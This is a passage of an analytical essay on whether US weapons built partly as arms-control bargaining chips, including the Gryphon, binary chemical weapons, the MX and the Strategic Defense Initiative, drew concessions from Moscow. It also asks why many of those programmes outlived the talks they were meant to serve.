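By the official count, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by the treaty's deadline in June 1991. Woolf's figure of approximately 1,750 for the Soviet side is a little low. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, and the American total included 234 Pershing IIs and 443 Gryphons. Most of the other American missiles were older Pershings. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because a Pershing II could hit the Soviet Union but an SS-20 could not hit the United States. Cooper adds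 that the American missiles had made a short-warning attack on command centres in Moscow possible for the first time.

This was the most thorough of the American trades because it ended the programme as well as eliminating the missiles. But each side could remove the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying a missile, and the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The Gryphon was a land-based version of the navy's Tomahawk, so the United States kept making and improving a very similar missile for use at sea.

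The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. Sixteen days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched Tomahawk, which flew more than 500 kilometres. The army has since fielded Typhon, a launcher that can fire Tomahawks, and took one to the Philippines in April 2024. Cooper wants more conventional missiles of this kind in Asia, and more in Europe than were planned for Germany when he wrote.

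Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. In August 2025 it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such missiles, and in January 2026 it fired another Oreshnik, this time at western Ukraine. The new American missiles carry conventional warheads, while the Oreshnik can carry nuclear ones. The INF Treaty kept ground-launched missiles of this range out of the American arsenal for about three decades, but the United States and Russia still knew how to make them when it ended.

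### Binary chemical weapons

A binary chemical weapon keeps two less dangerous chemicals in separate containers until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. This makes it safer to store and transport than a shell filled with the agent. The United States had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, and in 1982 the Reagan administration asked Congress for money to begin again with binary ones. It argued that the old stockpile was deteriorating, that the Soviet Union had a bigger one, and that Moscow had little reason to accept a ban with inspections while the American arsenal decayed on its own. The administration was seeking such a ban at the same time, and in April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva. This was another dual-track approach, like NATO's but without a fixed date.

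Vice President Bush had to break tied Senate votes twice in 1983 to save the request for binary weapons, and Congress did not approve production money until 1985. In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and in August his government accepted mandatory inspections at short notice. The US Army assembled its first binary artillery shells that December.

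On 1 June 1990 Bush, now president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and cut each country's stockpile to 5,000 tons. By then the army was struggling to keep production going because two companies had refused to sell it a chemical it needed, so, as with Safeguard, a president was giving up a programme he might not have been able to finish. The agreement never took effect, but American production stopped in 1990 and did not resume. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, then banned chemical weapons.

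The United States destroyed its binary weapons along with its older stockpile, finishing in July 2023. Soviet chemists, however, had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, some of them intended for binary weapons. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the work in the early 1990s. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, which Russia denies. The Convention led to the destruction of tens of thousands of tons of chemical agent, but the knowledge of how to make more remains.

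### Did the leverage produce the agreements?

The United States gave up these weapons whether or not they influenced Moscow, so they did not become permanent. If they had no influence, the money spent on them was wasted. The dispute over their influence therefore bears mostly on whether a government should build such leverage.

Woolf argues that the Soviet Union had reasons of its own to sign. In 1972 it may have doubted that missile defence was affordable or would work, and might have sought limits even without Safeguard. In 1987 its leader wanted to transform the country and lighten its military burden. Under earlier leaders, the Soviet Union had walked out of talks when American missiles arrived, and Woolf concludes that deployment alone was probably not enough to secure a treaty.

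Cooper calls this "somewhat disingenuous". Moscow agreed to resume talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office, and his rise cannot explain a treaty signed in 1972. Cooper also suggests that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, though he acknowledges that some recent scholars question how much the arms race damaged the Soviet economy.

The January 1985 date is good evidence against crediting Gorbachev with the whole turnaround. It also weakens Woolf's point about the walkout, which lasted only about fourteen months and may have been a last attempt to split NATO. But agreeing to talk was a much smaller step than offering to destroy 1,846 missiles, as Gorbachev did. Because the talks covered space weapons too, Moscow may have returned more because of the Strategic Defense Initiative than the missiles in Europe. Cooper also relies on the recollections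 of American officials, several of whom told him that the deployments had been decisive. They were well placed to see how the Soviet negotiators behaved, but less so to know why, and they were judging a policy they had helped carry out.

Woolf's explanation is also incomplete. Gorbachev may have wanted to cut his missile force, but that doesn't show that he would have scrapped every SS-20 if NATO had deployed nothing. He could certainly make cuts without a trade, as he did in December 1988, when he announced that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and asked for nothing in return. But in 1987 he did secure the removal of missiles that could hit Moscow with little warning, and it is hard to believe that this had no effect on his decision.

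The disagreement over 1972 is narrower than Cooper suggests, because Woolf never uses Gorbachev to explain the ABM Treaty. She attributes it to cost and technical doubt, but offers no Soviet evidence for this. There is some evidence that Moscow wanted limits early. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* quotes a June 1970 memorandum in which Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to allow missile defences only against attacks by third countries. The Senate voted to expand Safeguard two months later, so the expansion can't have prompted the Soviet interest.

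Earlier American decisions may have changed the Soviet position on missile defence. Moscow refused to discuss limits in 1967 but was proposing them by 1970. In between, the United States committed itself to building its own defence and developed multiple warheads, which could overwhelm the system around Moscow. Cooper credits both. If the warheads mattered more, the United States kept the weapon that did more to change the Soviet position, and Safeguard contributed less than its supporters claimed. *Salt I* (1978), an early assessment of the agreements, praised the ABM Treaty for easing the arms competition but warned that pursuing bargaining chips could make arms control harder.

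The timing of the chemical weapons talks fits both explanations. Gorbachev made his main concessions after Congress had approved production but before the army had finished any shells. Cooper's theory would account for this, since a rival can respond to a weapon it expects as well as to one that exists. But in the same year, 1987, Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspections for medium-range missiles, which suggests a general change in Soviet policy that had little to do with binary shells.

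## Programmes that outlived the talks: multiple warheads, cruise missiles, the MX and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The United States kept several other weapons that officials had defended as leverage or thought of trading. Not all of them began as bargaining chips. Nixon wanted multiple warheads for their own sake, and Reagan refused to trade missile defence when Moscow made him an offer. The cruise missile comes closest to what critics describe, because it began partly as a bargaining chip and the armed forces then decided they wanted it.

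| Programme | Numbers | In service | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple warheads on Minuteman III | 550 missiles with three warheads each | 1970–2014 | The missile remains, with one warhead. Its replacement, Sentinel, is in development. |
| Air-launched cruise missile | More than 1,700 | 1982 to the present | A new nuclear cruise missile for bombers, in development |
| Nuclear Tomahawk for ships and submarines | Fewer than 400 | From 1984; ashore from the early 1990s; retired by 2013 | A new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, in development |
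| B-1B bomber | 100 | 1986 to the present | The B-21 |
| MX | 50 deployed | 1986–2005 | None, though Minuteman III inherited some of its warheads |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | No weapon deployed | 1984–1993 | Two successor agencies and the Golden Dome programme |

### Multiple warheads

Lyndon Johnson authorised the development of multiple warheads in January 1965. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, gives the official reasons as hedging against Soviet missile defences and adding firepower cheaply. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs, but it could double or triple the number of warheads on them without building more silos. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968, fifteen months before SALT began.

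A ban on multiple warheads would have been easiest to verify before testing finished, because satellites and radar could observe flight tests. Once a design worked, telling a missile with three warheads from a missile with one would have required inspectors at the silos. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven flight tests of ICBMs with multiple warheads and had scheduled 21 more over the following year.

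Gerard Smith, the chief SALT negotiator, wanted to use this interval. His "Stop Where We Are" proposal would have frozen the number of missile launchers on both sides and banned multiple warheads and missile defences. He warned that a treaty that left some weapons unrestricted would merely "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to present the proposal to the Soviet delegation. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, partly defends Nixon on Arms Control Wonk (2012), noting that Soviet programmes were going ahead during the talks and that the Pentagon opposed Smith's idea.

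Congress still wanted a ban on multiple warheads, so the administration proposed one in April 1970. The proposal prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspection. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. Each government's proposal would have let its own programme continue. The Americans, who had almost finished testing, could have kept making and storing the warheads, while the Soviet Union could have kept learning how to build them.

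Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the inspections to make sure Moscow refused. *Salt I* considers a kinder explanation, that he meant to drop the demand later as a concession, but says this idea would have been badly misplaced because Washington had given Moscow no reason to think it wanted a ban. The Soviet side may not have wanted one either. Its delegation never raised the subject in the exploratory talks of late 1969, and nobody knows how Moscow would have answered Smith's proposal.

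In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that multiple warheads were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". American officials thought they were gaining a lasting lead. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles allowed under SALT I would carry about 5,900 American warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger assured senators that the lead would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed multiple warheads of its own.

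By then the ABM Treaty had removed much of the need for extra warheads, but the United States kept deploying them to maintain its numerical lead. This resembles entrenchment, except that the programme had never been justified by negotiations, and Nixon had wanted to protect the warheads from the talks.

The lead did not last. Soviet tests began in the summer of 1973, and Kieninger dates the first deployments to 1974. Cooper puts the gap between the two countries at five years. The Soviet Union then began adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs, which were bigger than the American ones and could carry more weight.

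SALT I made this worse for the United States. The Department of Defense's official history *SALT II* explains that the agreement had allowed Moscow more missiles and a greater total payload to compensate for the American lead in warheads and accuracy. The agreement did not prevent the Soviet Union from catching up in both, and when it did, it kept the extra missiles and payload.

Multiple warheads also favour whoever fires first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With ten on each, 20 missiles could destroy all 100. In 1969 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Smith headed, warned that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads, more than three for every Minuteman silo.

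American officials disagreed about how much danger this created. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a successful strike on the Minuteman silos with the Soviet missiles of the day would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the air force considered the threat grossly overdrawn. Missile submarines would also survive to retaliate. Civilians in the defence secretary's office worried more, because they wanted accurate land-based missiles available for limited strikes. The United States could still deter an attack, but it had helped to create a problem that it spent many years trying to solve.

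Kissinger tried to trade the American lead in multiple warheads while some of it remained. In May 1973 he proposed a freeze on testing multiple warheads for land-based missiles, which would have stopped the Soviet programme and left the American one in place. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The following March he offered Moscow a larger total force in return for fewer missiles with multiple warheads, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of those as well. When Kissinger raised a similar exchange that August, Schlesinger dismissed it because he thought such a lead was worth little if the missiles lacked accuracy and payload.

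At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford provisionally agreed that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The United States had planned to build only about 1,050 such missiles, Minuteman IIIs and submarine-launched Poseidons, so the limit did not require it to cut its plans.

After START II failed, the United States reduced each Minuteman III to a single warhead anyway, finishing in 2014. It kept the ability to put more back, and its submarine-launched missiles still carry several each. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

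### Cruise missiles

The Pentagon proposed a new long-range cruise missile in June 1972, within a month of the SALT I signing. In *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, Huisken (1980) attributes the proposal mainly to Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and John Foster, the Pentagon's research director. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up. Foster worried that Soviet air defences might one day shoot down ballistic missile warheads. Huisken thinks neither had a convincing use for the weapon.

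The American cruise missile programme also had what Huisken calls a "strong 'bargaining chip' element". The Soviet navy already had cruise missiles, and early in SALT I Moscow had refused to discuss them. American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable. Huisken considers the threat from these Soviet missiles marginal. If he is right, the United States had little to gain from the trade it originally had in mind.

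William Clements, who became deputy defence secretary in 1973, gave a different account. In a 1977 interview quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010), he said the programme began when he described the new technology at a National Security Council meeting and Kissinger approved his proposal to go ahead. Laird and Foster had launched the programme before Clements joined the Pentagon, so he was probably remembering a decision to continue it. His account still connects Kissinger with the missile at an early stage.

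Writers on arms control often attribute to Kissinger a remark that he had not expected the Pentagon to fall in love with the cruise missile. The remark is unverified, so it is not reliable evidence of what he intended. The change in the Pentagon's attitude is easier to document.

The missile was much better than its sponsors had needed. It fit in a submarine's torpedo tube, looked about as big as a seagull on radar and flew less than 200 feet above moderately hilly ground. Because it flew slowly, navigation errors had time to build up. To correct its course, it measured the ground below at intervals with a radar altimeter and compared the readings with digital maps of ground height along its route. Engineers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target, and in tests it flew more than 2,000 miles.

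In 1976 the Pentagon changed the submarine missile's role from attacking the Soviet homeland to regional use, mainly in Europe. In 1977 it started work on a ground-launched version, which became the Gryphon, while the Carter administration planned a large force of air-launched missiles for old B-52 bombers. That year two American analysts, Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis, added the economic argument that Moscow would have to spend an estimated $10 billion to $15 billion on new air defences, money it might otherwise put into offensive weapons.

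These uses made the missile harder to trade. Huisken dates serious Soviet concern to late 1974 or early 1975, when Washington still did not know what it wanted the weapon for. That was probably the easiest time to give it up. As American and allied enthusiasm grew, the negotiators had less freedom to accept limits. But not everyone shared this enthusiasm. Leslie Gelb reported in The New York Times in January 1976, in an article cited by *Salt I*, that cruise missiles were causing conflict within the American military as well as with Moscow.

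As with multiple warheads, Washington paid little attention to what would happen when the Soviet Union caught up. Huisken found no evidence that the prospect of Soviet cruise missiles influenced American decisions, even though officials readily admitted that Moscow would probably build them. In the early 1970s the United States was reducing its air defences because it saw little threat from Soviet bombers. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviet Union had been testing an air-launched cruise missile at ranges of about 750 miles.

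Arms control affected the three versions very differently. The INF Treaty eliminated the ground-launched missile. START I counted air-launched missiles as part of a bomber's load and left out sea-launched ones, although both governments made political promises outside the treaty to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones each. The conventional Tomahawk flourished, and the US Navy has fired it in many campaigns since first using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. Krepon argues that nuclear cruise missiles were not very useful to major powers and that the success of conventional ones helped turn the Pentagon's interest away from nuclear weapons. If he is right, the US failure to trade away this bargaining chip had at least one good effect.

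The United States eventually gave up the nuclear Tomahawk, though no treaty required it. In September 1991 President George Bush ordered nuclear cruise missiles off American ships and submarines, and Gorbachev announced a similar step days later. The Tomahawks stayed in storage until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them, which the navy had done by 2013.

Five years later the Trump administration proposed a new one, again partly for leverage. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the missile might persuade Russia to negotiate over short-range nuclear weapons, and that the United States might reconsider the missile if Russia reduced those weapons and returned to compliance with its treaties. The Biden administration tried to cancel the missile in 2022, but Congress kept funding it and in 2023 passed a law requiring it to be operational by 2034. It was still in development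 in 2026.

Cooper lists this missile among his sources of leverage and suggests studying whether some existing Tomahawks could carry nuclear warheads until it is ready. His draft treaty would ban or tightly limit land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but it would only count sea-launched missiles such as this one towards each country's overall total, so the new missile would stay in service even if the talks fully succeeded.

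### The B-1, cancelled for nothing and built anyway

In April 1974, as Kissinger was running out of things to offer Moscow, he privately considered giving up either the B-1, a new long-range bomber, or the Trident missile submarine. Kieninger describes Kissinger as toying with the idea. The United States continued both programmes.

Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in June 1977 without asking for anything in return. Critics complained that he had thrown away a bargaining chip. The bomber gave him little leverage, however, because he had campaigned against it the year before, and Soviet leaders could reasonably expect him to cancel it without concessions from them. He also had an alternative in the air-launched cruise missile, which an old B-52 could fire from well outside Soviet air defences and which took on a much larger role because the B-1 was cancelled.

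Carter had stopped production of the B-1 bomber, but the air force kept flying the prototypes, and a fourth joined the tests in 1979. When Reagan revived the bomber in October 1981, the contractors still had a working design and recent test results. The air force bought 100 of a modified version, the B-1B, and received the last in 1988. It kept the cruise missiles too. The B-1B lost its nuclear role in the 1990s. About 45 remain in service as conventional bombers and are due to be replaced by the new B-21.

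### The MX and the Midgetman

Multiple warheads had made American ICBMs vulnerable to a Soviet first strike, and the MX was meant to be a powerful ICBM that could survive one. A trade might have stopped it early. In the 1982 Christian Science Monitor column, the former negotiator says that the two sides could have agreed in SALT II to deploy no new land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but the Carter administration declined. Its refusal was understandable, because the ban would have left Moscow with the large missiles it already had.

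Woolf notes that when the Scowcroft Commission settled for putting the MX in vulnerable silos in 1983, its members recognised that the missile could be destabilising because it would be both a threat and a tempting target. They still wanted 100 of them, partly to win reductions in heavy Soviet ICBMs. They also recommended a small, single-warhead missile, later nicknamed Midgetman, that could move on a heavy truck.

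Reagan made the argument himself in *The Washington Post* on 24 May 1983, under the headline "The MX: A Key to Arms Reduction", and the House voted that day to release money for flight tests. He made it again in March 1985, when he asked for 21 more missiles as new talks opened in Geneva. Max Kampelman, his chief negotiator there, flew home to lobby the House, which approved the request by 219 votes to 213. But within months Congress limited deployment to 50 until the administration found a safer way to base the missile. The first missile went on alert in Wyoming in late 1986 and the fiftieth two years later.

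Woolf and Cooper disagree about how START affected these missile programmes. Woolf says that the treaty's limits "did not restrain the program" and that the MX never really served as a bargaining chip. Cooper says that START led the United States to curtail MX production, drop a plan to carry some of the missiles on trains, and cancel the Midgetman before deployment. In his view, arms control had closed the gap these weapons were supposed to close.

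Much of the conflict between Woolf and Cooper disappears when the missiles already deployed are considered separately from the plans to build more. Woolf is right about the deployed missiles. START did not require the United States to remove any of its 50 MX missiles, and the treaty's limits left plenty of room for them. Cooper is describing the production line, the plan to base missiles on trains, and the companion missile, the Midgetman, all of which ended soon after the treaty. President Bush stopped the rail plan in September 1991, less than two months after signing START, and announced the end of MX production and of the Midgetman the following January.

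Cooper's explanation of why they ended is less convincing. Congress had imposed the limit of 50 in 1985, six years before START. The treaty permitted mobile missiles carrying up to 1,100 warheads, so it did not oblige Bush to cancel anything. Between the signing and his announcements, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup and then the Soviet Union collapsed, which greatly reduced the threat and the case for spending more. START probably helped, because it halved the number of warheads on the heaviest Soviet missiles and so made new American missiles harder to justify. But Bush might well have cancelled these weapons without it.

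The build-up did not obviously speed up the treaty, either. Woolf points out that American defence spending rose by about a third between 1981 and 1986 with no progress in START. The talks took nine years, and the new American weapons slowed the final stage because negotiators had to agree on how to count each one. Cooper can answer that Moscow accepted limits on heavy and mobile missiles, the two kinds that most worried Washington, after the Reagan administration had started to build its own.

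The 50 deployed missiles eventually became a bargaining chip. In his January 1992 State of the Union address, Bush offered to eliminate every MX if the former Soviet states gave up all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. A dated public offer from a president, with stated terms, was the kind of evidence missing in 1983. Russia agreed to the exchange in START II a year later. Woolf thinks nobody could have predicted this during the earlier debates.

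The treaty never took effect, but the United States retired the MX anyway, between 2002 and 2005, while Russia kept the heavy SS-18s that the MX was supposed to remove. The MX therefore failed as a bargaining chip, even though it did not become permanent. The air force moved some of the MX's warheads to Minuteman III and used its rocket stages to launch satellites.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

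On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The following year the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to study lasers, orbiting interceptors and other defences against a large missile attack, none of which was close to working.

Some of Reagan's advisers thought that this made the programme an excellent bargaining chip. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser until late 1985, hoped to exchange limits on it for deep cuts in Soviet ICBMs. George Shultz and Paul Nitze were also interested in such a bargain. Shultz reasoned that the United States could safely promise not to deploy defences for some years, since it would have nothing ready to deploy. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and Richard Perle opposed any limits. Reagan wanted the defences themselves, not a bargaining chip,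 and he repeatedly offered to share them with Moscow.

Gorbachev made his offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Over two days he and Reagan discussed halving their strategic forces, then eliminating them within ten years, and finally abolishing all nuclear weapons. In exchange, Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep work on space-based defences inside the laboratory. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the laboratory restriction, and the summit ended without an agreement. He told Gorbachev he had promised the American people he would not give up the programme.

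This comes very close to the imaginary test of motive in which the other side offers everything asked of it. Reagan turned down what may have been the largest concession either superpower ever proposed, to protect a system that did not exist. The two governments might not have been able to carry out such a plan, since neither leader had settled it with his military or his allies. The laboratory restriction might also have been a small sacrifice for the United States, because the technology was so immature. Reagan feared that it would end the programme, and he may have been right about Congress, which would have had less reason to pay for defences that nobody could test.

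Reagan then got much of what he wanted without accepting limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making such limits a condition for the INF Treaty. In 1989 his government dropped the same condition for START, and the United States signed both treaties without new restrictions on missile defence. Soviet fear of the programme may have helped to restart the talks in 1985, but it does not explain why Moscow stopped asking for limits.

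A better explanation for the later change is that the fear had faded. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued in Moscow that the Soviet Union could overcome such defences cheaply and should not let them hold up an agreement. Two weeks later Gorbachev separated the INF Treaty from the issue. That decision had other causes too, but by 1989 Moscow evidently thought it could tolerate an American research programme, so the United States could no longer have traded it for much.

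The Strategic Defense Initiative spent roughly $30 billion in its first decade and deployed nothing. In 1991 George H. W. Bush reduced its goal from stopping a mass Soviet attack to stopping a limited or accidental one. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the agency the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles of the kind Iraq had fired in the Gulf War. It was renamed again in 2002, as the Missile Defense Agency, and the George W. Bush administration put long-range interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against North Korea and, potentially, Iran. The United States has 44 of these interceptors, fewer than the ABM Treaty originally allowed, but the treaty would have banned a nationwide defence of any size.

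In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from attack by major powers as well as smaller ones. The order revived the aim of 1983 and the plan to put interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion. That same month, Russia and China condemned the plan in a joint statement as deeply destabilising, objecting in particular to the interceptors in space. The Pentagon was still developing the system in 2026.

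## How a programme gains defenders, and what decides whether it stays

Some of the weapons that outlived the talks had powerful backers from the start. The cruise missile gained most of its backers later, and critics of bargaining chips think this is what usually happens. In an early account of the process, Hayes described how money goes into a programme, engineers complete one phase after another, and officers and officials come to see it as a professional achievement. The weapon also attracts what Hayes called believers in government, universities and the public, who become convinced that the country needs it.

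Political scientists call a process path-dependent when early choices make later reversal harder. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson drew on the economist Brian Arthur's explanation of why a market can settle on an inferior technology: starting costs are high and nobody wants to pay them twice, people get better at what they already do, an arrangement becomes more useful as others adapt to it, and people back whatever they expect to last. All of this applies to weapons. A missile needs factories, improves with testing, depends on bases and aircraft modified for it, and appears in budget plans years ahead.

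Path dependence is a stronger claim than persistence because it implies that things could have gone differently early on. Multiple warheads are a poor example of path dependence, since Nixon and the Pentagon wanted them throughout. A good example would be a weapon that started with few supporters and gained many for reasons the programme itself created.

### How support builds up

The process tends to begin when a weapon is in trouble. In December 1982, the House refused money to produce the MX missile. The following May, a new House with more Democrats released money for flight tests by 239 to 186. Between the two votes, the Scowcroft Commission had presented the missile partly as leverage. A group of moderate Democrats led by Les Aspin had also offered their support in return for a more flexible American position in the talks and a commitment to the small Midgetman missile. The two votes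 are not perfectly comparable, because flight tests were an easier request than production. Still, the negotiating argument helped to save the MX, and the commitment to Midgetman was part of the deal.

Friman, a political scientist who studied how governments win support at home for international economic agreements, distinguished side-payments to opponents from attempts to redefine the issue. The MX compromise used both, with the Midgetman missile as a side-payment. Calling the MX a bargaining chip redefined the issue, because legislators who doubted the MX then had to consider whether voting against it would weaken the negotiators in Geneva.

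Once a programme is funded, people come to depend on the money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* summarises critics' view that arms makers lobby politicians for confrontational policies that justify buying weapons, and that they shape how senior officials think. Contractors can also give legislators a local reason to support a programme by placing work in their states. By the usual count, work on the B-1B bomber went to more than 5,000 suppliers in 48 states.

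That spread left few senators without constituents in the programme, but it does not show that contracts decide votes. In *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970* (1974), Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found that senators' general ideology explained their votes on Safeguard much better than the economic benefit to their states did. James Lindsay's 1990 study of congressional voting on strategic weapons also found that policy views outweighed local interests. Neither result rules out a small effect, which could decide the outcome when the Senate splits 50 to 50. Contractors may also matter more between votes than during them, by keeping a design team together, as the B-1's makers did after Carter cancelled production.

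A programme becomes harder to remove when a military service plans around it. The Pentagon proposed its long-range cruise missile in 1972 without a convincing use for it. By June 1978, according to a New York Times analysis quoted by Arms Control Wonk, the programme was becoming the most extensive and expensive weapons development in the Pentagon's history. Carter had by then cancelled the B-1 bomber, which left the air force relying on the missile to keep its old B-52s useful, so giving it up would have meant redesigning the bomber force. This is the best American example of path dependence, because much of the demand for the missile came from decisions officials made after the programme had begun.

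Allies can also plan around a weapon and then resist losing it. Five NATO countries agreed to host the Euromissiles, and by 1987 some people in the alliance did not want to give them up. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's outgoing supreme commander, publicly criticised the coming treaty. West Germany owned 72 older Pershing missiles, with warheads in American custody, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to scrap them only in August 1987, under heavy pressure. Allies can become attached even to a weapon in storage. In 2009 a commission appointed by Congress reported that some Asian allies would be very concerned if the United States retired the nuclear Tomahawk, which had been stored ashore since the early 1990s. The United States gave up the missiles in both cases.

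Meanwhile the remaining cost falls, which raises the builder's price in the model above. In 1972 Kissinger's office estimated that a missile defence site at Washington would cost only about $100 million more than the planned one in Montana, which the United States was giving up, because the Washington site could use many of the same components. This argument for building at Washington failed, but a similar one helped the B-1 four years after its cancellation, when Reagan could buy a bomber that had already flown.

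Supporters may eventually reject the bargaining-chip argument that once helped them. By October 1985, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985), some supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative thought it too important to bargain away. The programme was then about eighteen months old, with no weapon in production and no ally depending on one. It had gained committed supporters before most of its contracts, so these steps need not happen in a fixed order, and a president's enthusiasm can replace several of them.

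Not every programme that gains defenders becomes permanent. Congress closed Safeguard even though it had contractors, believers, a completed site and roughly $6 billion behind it. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* recounts Kissinger's complaint that every new weapon had to face repeated objections, which is the opposite of the problem the critics describe. It lists the B-70 bomber, missile defence, the B-1, the MX and the Trident II submarine missile as cancelled or delayed. The B-1, the MX and the Trident II were delayed but in service by 1990, and only the other two programmes had ended.

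The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), which favours a strong nuclear arsenal, lists similar cases in which the United States held back without an equal Russian response, including the B-1, the missile defences of the 1970s and nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States later revived the B-1, built new missile defences and began work on a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. Unilateral cancellations have therefore tended not to last, although the treaties that banned the Euromissiles and limited missile defence did not last either.

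### What ratification costs

A treaty can strengthen the weapons programmes it does not limit. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 out of 100 can block it, while a weapons budget needs only a simple majority. If senators are ranked from most to least supportive of arms control, a budget vote depends on a senator near the middle, but a treaty depends on the 67th, who is much more likely to want new weapons. In return for supporting the treaty, that senator can demand programmes that a majority might otherwise have refused.

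Bargaining starts earlier, inside the administration. Miller (1984) argues in *Politics over Promise* that domestic politics limited arms control at least as much as Soviet resistance did. Agencies that lose something in an agreement want compensation elsewhere, and officials who lose the internal argument can take it to Congress. The Joint Chiefs of Staff usually supported signed treaties, partly because the administration had already met their main demands by the time an agreement reached the Senate.

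The pattern predates SALT. According to Miller, Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 but could not persuade the Joint Chiefs, and doubted that the Senate would approve a ban without their support. He settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, and won the Chiefs' support by promising, among other safeguards, a vigorous underground testing programme. The United States eventually carried out about 800 underground tests, nearly four times as many as it had conducted in the atmosphere.

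In 1972 Laird and the Joint Chiefs made their support for SALT I depend, fairly explicitly, on a broad programme of new strategic weapons. According to the Department of Defense history of SALT II, the Joint Chiefs also agreed to the talks on condition that research and development of new offensive systems continued. In its briefing notes, Kissinger's office asked Congress to help make the agreements effective by approving them early and strongly supporting a new missile submarine, the B-1 and the missile defence of Washington.

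According to the notes, the submarine and the bomber would be nearly ready when the five-year freeze ended, which would give Moscow a reason to negotiate again. So the agreement that traded away most of Safeguard also became an argument for building the next bargaining chips. The Washington site was never built. The submarine became the Trident, which entered service in 1981, and the navy is now building its successor.

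The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The administration may have conceded more than it needed to, although the weapons it promised may also explain the large margin. According to the Department of Defense history, Nixon made another concession to a likely critic, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences, by letting him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the next round of talks. Jackson chose General Edward Rowny, who spent six years on the delegation, then resigned and campaigned against the treaty those talks produced.

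That treaty was SALT II. In June 1979, eleven days before signing it, Carter approved full-scale development of the MX missile. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM. In December, with the treaty still before the Senate, he announced a plan to increase defence spending by about 5 percent a year after inflation. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The missile and the larger budgets went ahead anyway. Senators who wanted more weapons in return for supporting the treaty had already been given much of what they wanted, and they did not have to give it up when the treaty failed.

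The Obama administration made a bigger promise in 2010 to win approval of New START. It planned to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads, and well over $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, and it expired in February 2026, while the new ICBM, submarine and bomber were still in development or production. Many of the old systems were wearing out, so the United States would probably have replaced them even without a treaty. The promise mainly made it harder for a later Congress to ask how many replacements the country needed.

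In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021), a former Pentagon official and a sceptic of arms control, looks at the same bargains from the other side. He complains that the United States cut its arsenal under successive treaties and then often failed to modernise what remained. He also quotes William Van Cleave, a member of the SALT I delegation, who saw an "apparent inconsistency" in claiming that a treaty would achieve its aims only if the United States also built the weapons it left unrestricted. Van Cleave was criticising the treaty, but an opponent of the weapons could make the same point. The best answer is that a limit on numbers does not stop a rival from improving its missiles. That justifies research and some replacements, but not every programme that a military service or senator attaches to a treaty.

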